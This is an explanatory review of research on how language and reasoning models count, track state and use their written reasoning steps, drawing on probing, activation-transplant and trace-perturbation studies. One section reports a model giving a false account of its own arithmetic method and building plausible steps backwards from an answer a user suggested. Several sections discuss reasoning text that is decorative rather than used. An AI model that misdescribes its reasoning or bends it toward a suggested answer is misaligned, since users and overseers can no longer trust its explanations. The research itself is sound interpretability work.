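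Interventions show that the models use these states. In unnumbered lists, Shan and colleagues replaced the activations for one item with those for the next, such as the fifth item's with the sixth's. A model that relies on these activations to keep its place should then skip the sixth record and list the seventh. Qwen skipped ahead in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21. In control trials, Qwen never skipped and Gemma skipped twice. After nearly all of the skips caused by the intervention, the model continued to the following record without further intervention.

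The transplanted activations may not contain a count. They cover the whole item, including the name of the city, and a model can use the last city it listed to find the next record without tracking how many came before.

The final number comes from the list rather than the passage. When Shan and colleagues blanked out the activations for the original records after the list was complete, accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. When they blanked out the list instead, accuracy fell to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma. So the model can finish by counting the items in a short, regular text, without a good representation of how many records the long passage contains.

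These results don't depend on the reasoning mode. Shan and colleagues switched reasoning off and told the models to write an unnumbered list of the records and then the total. Qwen got every record and the total right in 297 of 300 attempts, and Gemma in 229. Transplants made the models skip ahead about as often as before, in 25 of 30 trials for Qwen and 21 of 30 for Gemma. Blanking out the list cut correct totals from 100 to 12 out of 100 for Qwen and from 79 to 30 for Gemma.

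Both models had gone through reasoning training, so this can't show that a model without it would list records as well. But the small transformers that the same researchers trained from scratch without reinforcement learning developed the same two kinds of attention. The one that learned to write lists attended to one item at a time, while the one that answered directly spread its attention across items.

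### Counts that survive inside the network

A model that answers directly and gets a count wrong may still hold information about the right one. Dai and Fan examined their six open-weight models as they counted rows of identical items and answered immediately. They included reasoning models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and a non-reasoning one, Llama 3.3 70B. For rows within a model's counting capacity, the best regression on its activations, rounded to a whole number, gave the exact count 69 to 96% of the time.

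Beyond that capacity, no regression gave the exact count more than 11% of the time. But in five of the six models, the estimate from the earliest layer tested still rose by 0.3 to 0.5 for every item added to the row. In all six, the estimate from the last layer fell as the row grew. The networks therefore retain a rough indication of the row's size rather than the exact count. Dai and Fan fitted the regressions only on shorter rows, so some of the failure could lie in the regressions rather than the networks.

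They then tested whether the models used the count that the regression recovered from the activations. Shifting the activations at the last token of the prompt along the regression's direction almost never changed the answer. When they instead replaced the entire final-layer state at that token with one from a row of another length, the first token of the answer matched the other row in every trial. The regression's direction accounted for only 3 to 9% of the difference between two such states. That direction varied with the count, but the answer depended on the rest of the state at that token.

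To find where the running count is stored, Dai and Fan stopped partway through a row and replaced the activations for the last eight to twelve items with those from a row of a different length. They left the text unchanged and let the row continue. If the original row has 20 items, the other has 30, and five more follow, a model that continues from the transplanted count should answer 35 instead of 25. The models gave exactly the predicted answer in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma-4-26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Control transplants changed nothing. This is some of the best evidence that language models have a task model in the strict sense, here a running total that no token in the text records, though the transplant worked in fewer than half of the cases in two of the three models.

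Dai and Fan applied the same method to object tracking, replacing Gemma-4-26B's activations for the last swap in a list with activations from a different history. When Gemma answered immediately, its answers matched the other history in 28 to 59% of questions, depending on the test, compared with 13 to 39% after a control edit. When asked about the first swap, which differed between the two histories, it still reported what its own text said, so the edit had changed its representation of where the objects were without damaging its reading of the text. With reasoning on, Gemma went back through the list and undid the effect of the edit in 38 of 39 cases. Written steps can therefore lead to a correct answer even when the internal state at the start is wrong, as long as the text contains what the model needs to rebuild that state.

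Letter counting shows a similar gap between what a probe can read and what the model answers. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested pretrained and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 9 billion weights. They asked 10,000 questions, with correct answers split equally among one, two and three, and took the most likely next token as the model's answer. The pretrained models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and instruction tuning raised this only to about 40%. Yet in most layers, probes at the last token of the word gave the right count more than 80% of the time, even for words that the model got wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, the model for which they compared token positions, the probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

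Datta and colleagues then applied the network's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, which shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. Qwen2.5-3B answered "one" to almost everything, and its last layer raised the probability of that answer by about 30 percentage points. In Llama-3.2-3B, which spread its answers almost evenly, the corresponding rise was about 7 points. They conclude that a few late components suppress a correct count that the network has already computed.

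The evidence that the networks suppress the correct count is weaker than the evidence that probes can read it. Datta and colleagues measured suppression only on questions that the models answered incorrectly, where the wrong answer has to overtake the right one somewhere in the network. A last layer that supplies "one" by default, because no count has reached it, would produce much the same pattern. The probes may also have computed the count themselves from spelling information in the network. Either way, a network can have most of what it needs to count letters and still answer wrongly, so a wrong direct answer doesn't show that its representation of the word is poor. The study tested no reasoning models, so it doesn't show whether reasoning training would help this information reach the answer.

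### Words that acquire new meanings

In some problems, unlike counting, the model must first work out what the terms mean. Reasoning models do better than non-reasoning models on such problems. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) looked for a reason inside QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained from Qwen2.5-32B. They used BlocksWorld, a planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, and a disguised version that replaces the names of the actions with unrelated words, such as "attack" for "pick up". QwQ solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of the disguised ones. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, prompted to work in steps, solved 38% of the ordinary puzzles and none of the disguised ones.

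Kharlapenko and colleagues disguised the puzzles with 15 sets of names and averaged QwQ's activations over its mentions of each action. In one set, "attack" meant "pick up". As QwQ wrote, its activations for "attack" became more similar to those for the words that meant "pick up" in the other sets, until the similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. QwQ seems to develop a representation of what each action does that is partly independent of the action's name. The names still mattered, since its accuracy ranged from 5 to 47% depending on which were used.

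In the first of three causal tests, they took activations from late in successful solutions and blended them into an early part of new attempts, with a weight of one third. This raised accuracy by up to 10 points for some sets of names, though the average gain was much smaller. Activations averaged over all the sets worked best, which suggests that the useful part is the meaning the sets share. But in the early layers even random numbers helped, perhaps because they weakened the misleading ordinary meanings of the words. The activations from successful solutions did clearly better than random numbers only from about layer 20.

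In the second test, they replaced the activations for each action with the average over all sets of names. QwQ did better when each action received its own average than when they shuffled the averages among the actions. But it kept reasonable accuracy even when every action received the same activations, so it can't depend heavily on these representations. In the third test, subtracting the refined activations lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones. The effects in all three tests are small and in the same direction.

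The most informative comparison is with QwQ's pretrained parent. When Kharlapenko and colleagues had the parent read QwQ's written steps, its activations changed in almost the same way as QwQ's, but slightly more slowly. They conclude that language models in general adapt this way, and that reasoning models differ in producing the long text that causes the adaptation. Their conclusion agrees with the experiments in which Zhang and colleagues gave one model another model's steps. The comparison doesn't show that the parent could use the adapted representations, because the parent broke down on such long texts when the researchers tried to steer it.

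Models often fail to use what they have learned from a text. Lepori and colleagues arranged unrelated words on an invisible grid and showed models a long sequence in which each word was a neighbour of the one before it. In four open models without reasoning training, the activations came to mirror the grid, with those for neighbouring words closer together. The models then saw examples of a rule, such as "move two squares down", and had to apply it to a new word. The best accuracy was around 40%, on the smaller grid. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75%, so they could often infer the rule but usually couldn't apply it to the grid in their activations.

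Leading reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both of the Gemini models tested solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 reasoning tokens usually lowered its accuracy, while switching off reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes improved its accuracy a lot. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then relied on its activations instead of faulty written steps, but they couldn't examine the activations of these closed models.

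### A better start or a better state built while writing

The claim that a reasoning model has a better internal state after reading a question, before it writes anything, needs its own evidence. The modest gains that Zhang and colleagues measured leave this possible, especially in mathematics and in the layers they didn't probe. None of the internal studies of counting compares a model before and after reasoning training. A proper test would probe every layer of the same model before and after that training, then use transplants of internal states to check whether any improvement affects its direct answers.

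The other claim is that a reasoning model builds a better internal state as it writes. This has much stronger support, including the distinct states found in written lists and Gemma's recovery from a transplanted history. But such states also appear in hybrid models with reasoning switched off, and pretrained models can come close to them by reading a reasoning model's text. Reasoning training therefore seems to help largely by teaching the model to write the right text. For example, a reasoning model that has spelled out "strawberry" and marked three r's is in a better state to answer than before it began, and an ordinary model that reads the same lines may be too.

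## What correct written steps do and do not reveal

When a reasoning model spells out "strawberry", numbers the r's and answers three, its written steps may not prove that it knows how to count. Psychologists who study children are careful with this kind of evidence, because many children can recite the numbers and point at objects before they understand what counting is for.

### What a count has to get right

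In 1978 the psychologists Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel set out five principles of counting, which apply to letters as well as toys.

| Principle | What it requires | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one correspondence | Each item gets exactly one number | Adding a b that isn't there, as in "blueberrby" |
| Stable order | The numbers always come in the same order | Numbering three r's 1, 3, 2 |
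| Cardinality | The last number is the total | Marking three r's and answering two |
| Abstraction | The same procedure works for any kind of item | Counting 89 a's but only 19 section signs |
| Order irrelevance | Starting from the other end gives the same total | Finding three r's forwards and two backwards |

A child can learn "one, two, three, four" as a rhyme and touch one toy per word without understanding cardinality, in this case that "four" is the number of toys. When asked how many toys there are, such a child may count again.

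The cardinal principle is that the last number in a count is the size of the set. Psychologists test whether a child understands it by asking for a set of objects instead of a number. In the version that *Early number word learning* describes, the researchers ask a child to give a puppet one toy car, then two, and so on, and ask for fewer after each failure. They credit the child with the cardinal principle if the child correctly gives five cars at least two times out of three. Repeating the last number of a count is weaker evidence. When Bermejo and colleagues asked children in 2004 to count five objects starting from "three", many said there were seven, the last number they had counted.

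Mistakes are also ambiguous evidence of understanding. According to *Re-visiting the competence-performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles* (Le Corre, Van de Walle and colleagues, 2006), Gelman and Gallistel believed that children have the counting principles innately, in a non-verbal form, and that these guide them in learning the number words. If so, a child could understand a principle and still break it when counting.

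A language model can give a total that matches the last number in its own list by copying that number, so a match shows little. A written count also puts the running total in the text, whereas a task model in Dai and Fan's strict sense is a running summary that no token records. Even a perfect written count is therefore mainly evidence of a good procedure. The evidence for a task model is stronger if the language model also counts correctly from the other end, with unfamiliar symbols, or after someone has changed the tally.

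### An audit of counts on pictures

*Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) used the principles to audit how nine vision-language models, which take images as well as text, count objects in images. The study doesn't compare reasoning training with non-reasoning training, but it is useful here because it checks each step of a visible count as well as the total.

The model sees an image and gives the coordinates of the objects it wants to tag. A simple program draws a numbered dot at each point and returns the marked image. The model can then add more tags or answer. The program doesn't recognise objects, so the model has to find them itself. Jia and colleagues then pair the tags with the objects' true positions, at most one per object. A paired tag is on target. An extra tag near an object that already has one is a duplicate, a tag far from every object is a phantom, and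 an object without a tag is an omission.

In one photograph of 25 apples, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite placed 24 tags, each on a different apple, and answered 24. The answer was wrong, but the model's only error was missing one apple, which broke one-to-one correspondence. In a photograph of 46 logs, Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 46 tags and correctly answered 46. But the audit found one duplicate, one phantom and two logs without tags, so the two extra tags offset the two missed logs. The phantom may be a scoring artefact, since the true positions in these photographs are only approximate, but the duplicate is harder to attribute to scoring.

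The table gives errors per 100 objects, how often the announced total equalled the number of tags, and how often the total was exactly right on photographs of 8 to 80 objects.

| Model | Omissions | Duplicates | Phantoms | Total equals tags | Exact total, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47 | 11 | 45 | 95% | 17% |
| Grok 4.20 | 69 | 3 | 53 | 93% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15 | 1 | 13 | 90% | 45% |
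| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22 | 1 | 22 | 89% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28 | 4 | 21 | 89% | 22% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 31 | 30 | 86 | 81% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79 | 2 | 32 | 65% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78 | 8 | 55 | 51% | 21% |
| Grok 4.5 | 47 | 10 | 100 | 37% | 12% |

Qwen3-VL-8B respected cardinality more often than any other model, but it left almost half of the objects untagged. The instructions also made a high score easier to get by stating that the answer is normally the number of correctly placed tags. A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks the principle either, because the models couldn't delete single tags and were instructed not to count misplaced ones. When a model's total differed from its number of tags, the total was closer to the true count 83% of the time, and 96% of the time for Grok 4.5, which had the lowest score.

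To test order irrelevance, Jia and colleagues had four models tag the same 68 arrays of dots from top left to bottom right and then in reverse. Models can give different totals even when they repeat the same order, so agreement between repeats is the fair baseline. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave matching totals 87% of the time when it repeated an order and 86% when it reversed the order. Agreement fell from 65% on repeats to 44% on reversals for Flash-Lite, and from 65% to 13% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

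Part of the drop occurs because the reverse order is harder, as Flash-Lite's accuracy fell from 60% to 47%. When Jia and colleagues instead rotated the image by 180 degrees and kept the normal reading order, Flash-Lite's accuracy held up, but its totals still disagreed with the originals about 10 percentage points more often than repeats did. They attribute this to a remaining effect of order. The changed picture could also be the cause, because mirroring an image changed Flash-Lite's answer more than half the time even when it placed no tags.

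### Tampering with the tags

A model could estimate the number of objects first and then draw that many tags. To test for this, Jia and colleagues waited until the model had finished its first round of tagging, then secretly removed one correct tag or added one to an object the model had missed, and renumbered the rest. A model that works from the picture should replace a removed tag, or at least give the number of tags now in the picture.

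After a tag was removed, Gemini 3.7 Flash tagged the object again in 84% of cases, Flash-Lite in 57% and GPT-5 mini in 33%. The final answers of the two Gemini models matched the number of visible tags in 84% and 87% of cases. After a tag was added, Flash-Lite's answer included it on 94% of the dot arrays and 87% of the photographs. Qwen3-VL-8B looked more like the child who recites without understanding, because on photographs with a tag removed, it gave the visible number 98% of the time but restored the missing tag in only 15% of cases.

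Gemini 3.7 Flash relies on the tags when they are there, but it can evidently find the total in some other way. When Jia and colleagues allowed only one tag per turn, it stopped early and left 68% of the dots untagged, yet its total was exactly right on 85% of the arrays. It had also answered all of those arrays correctly without tags. Their conclusion that "the trace is the computation" for models that point accurately is therefore too strong.

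Written steps that look like a count can also be estimates. Jia and colleagues read 30 replies in which Gemini 3.7 Flash worked step by step through images of 80 or more dots. Six replies tallied the dots row by row, and all six were exact. The other 24 divided the image into regions, estimated the number of dots in each and added up the estimates. Eight of these were also exact, so more than half of the correct answers came with estimates rather than a real count.

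### A wrong description of a working method

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives direct evidence that a language model's written explanation can differ from the computation behind its answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, has to answer 36 + 59 in one word, it computes the sum along two parallel routes. One estimates that the sum is about 92, and the other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

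The full paper, in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, suggests that the mismatch arises because Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do arithmetic through a separate process that no text described.

Claude wrote no steps and described its method incorrectly, but this doesn't mean that it has a poor model of addition. Part of its internal machinery for addition transfers between contexts. The component that combines a final 6 with a final 9 is also active in quite different texts, such as tables of astronomical observations and academic citations. In one citation, Claude predicts 1995 as the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering implies a starting point of 1959. When the researchers replaced the component with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998.

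The explanation also came after the answer, so it couldn't have helped produce the answer. Steps that come before an answer can help, but a model can invent those too. In another example, Claude was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the prompt said that a person had got 4. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, and the researchers found that it had worked backwards to this value from the suggested 4 and the coming multiplication by 5. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 64, Claude computed 8 whatever answer the prompt suggested.

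These few selected cases come from one model, and Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only part of the computation, even for short prompts. The cases show that a model can invent correct-looking steps, but not how often this happens.

### Changing a step and watching the answer

Researchers can test many more cases by changing a written step and seeing whether the answer changes. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026; a different Jia) took problems that a model had solved correctly in several steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B, a non-reasoning model, followed the error.

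| Task | After a false number | After a false claim in words |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 4% | 7% |
| Counting objects in a description | 16% | 24% |
| True-or-false expressions | 19% | 23% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 65% | 19% |

On the grade-school problems, Gemma ignored almost every altered number without mentioning the change. Jia and Mu call such steps decorative, but the test shows only that Gemma didn't depend on the one altered step. Gemma could still read the question, so it could have redone the calculation in later steps.

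A common reply to doubts about written steps is that a model must use them to compute its answer when a task is too hard for a single pass. The multi-step arithmetic result supports this argument. GPT-5's long multiplications do too, since the model got most of them wrong without written working and nearly all of them right with it. The argument is much weaker for "strawberry", because no known limit stops a single pass from counting ten letters once the network has them. The model may use a correct letter-by-letter breakdown to get its answer, or it may write one alongside an answer it could have given anyway.

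In Jia and Mu's statistical model, difficulty accounts for nearly all of the explained variation, and the kind of change accounts for less than 1%. That can't be right for multi-step arithmetic alone, where a false number misled Gemma more than three times as often as a false claim in words. Jia and Mu also measure difficulty by how often Gemma solves the task, so the results may reflect Gemma's weaknesses as much as the tasks.

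The one reasoning model tested, a 7-billion-weight model distilled from R1, followed errors less often than Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B on harder material. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it followed them in 3% of cases, compared with 22% for Gemma and 63% for Llama. On BIG-Bench Hard, the figures were 17%, 41% and 66%. This could mean that reasoning training teaches a model to check its work, which would be an improvement in its written procedure.

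There are several reasons to be cautious about this. The three models come from different families. Jia and Mu credit reinforcement learning, but the reasoning model learned from R1's worked solutions. They also altered steps that came after the model's separate reasoning section. If that section remained in the context, the model could have taken the right answer from it. The model also solved only 38.5% of the grade-school problems to begin with, so the set-up probably held it back.

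Whether a model follows an error inserted into its written steps is not a simple measure of how good its task model is. A model that follows the error is using its written steps but has failed to detect that they no longer fit the question. Ignoring the error may reflect a better task model, or the answer may have been fixed before the model wrote anything.

Some tests of this kind leave the steps complete and change one in the middle. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished chain of steps mostly copies the answer stated in it, even if it used the steps to compute that answer when it wrote them. If so, such a test could make useful steps appear to have no effect, because the final line still contains the right answer. Jia and Mu avoid most of this problem by deleting the rest of the chain, though some of their false claims in words state a wrong answer that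 the model could copy.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced single steps with text of the same length from a different problem. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points when the replaced step belonged to a category that an earlier test had marked as dispensable. It fell by about 2 points when the step was chosen at random, so even ordinary steps were seldom essential individually. The exception was PrOntoQA, a logic benchmark in which each step depends closely on the others, where replacing a supposedly dispensable step reduced accuracy by almost 9 points.

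The content of written steps can still matter, because a model's internal state changes with the content of the steps it reads. A chain of steps can matter as a whole even if the model can correct or do without most of them.

### Steps that outlast their use

The forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* explains how reinforcement learning could leave useless steps in a model's written reasoning. When an attempt earns a reward, training makes everything in that attempt more likely, including text that didn't contribute to the success. The model may later learn to reach the answer in a single pass, but if the extra text isn't penalized, training doesn't push the model to drop it.

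The post tests this on a model trained with reinforcement learning to judge loan applications by a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. Its written reasoning often didn't mention the rule. When it reasoned first, the model followed the rule 99.5% of the time. When it had to decide immediately, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a decision. The post concludes that the reasoning steps were mostly vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

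That conclusion is too generous. With only two possible decisions, guessing would score 50% if the rule approves about half of the applicants. The model kept only about half of its advantage over guessing with the original prompt, and less than two-thirds with the other. Either the steps still helped, or changing the format hurt performance a lot.

The result is more interesting as evidence about the model's internal state, because the model couldn't have known the hidden rule before training and could often apply it afterwards without writing anything. PapersToAGI predicted this kind of improvement, although the result covers only a single simple rule that the training rewarded directly. Someone who saw only the long written reasoning would miss the improvement and might think the model still needed to work out each case.

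A commenter on the post argued that a length penalty would remove most vestigial steps, and noted that R1's training had no such penalty. The post's author agreed that it probably would. How much a model writes therefore depends partly on what its developer rewarded, so two LLMs with equally good models of a task could write very different amounts.

In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train several models on one kind of task at a time, including grade-school mathematics and questions about code. The written steps grew longer as accuracy rose, then became shorter while accuracy held steady. After training, the models did about as well with reasoning switched off as with it on. Singh and colleagues compare this to a person who has to concentrate while learning a skill and later performs it automatically.

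If this is right, long written reasoning can be a sign that a model is still learning a task, and short reasoning a sign that it has learned it. But the evidence for a smooth progression is thin. Singh and colleagues describe training for 100 rounds and examining the models every 50, which gives very few measurements of the change. They also report that the written reasoning became less correct as the answers improved. Part of that decline comes from their scoring, which counted reasoning as correct only if it skipped no steps, and shorter reasoning is more likely to skip some.

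The test on other tasks weakens the comparison with human skill. As their written steps got shorter, the models quickly got worse at the kinds of task they weren't being trained on, and longer training made this worse. A model that answers correctly with little or no working may therefore have learned one narrow task while losing some of its ability on others. We can't tell this apart from a better general grasp of the task by looking at the length of the steps, but we could by testing forced answers on both familiar and altered versions of the task.
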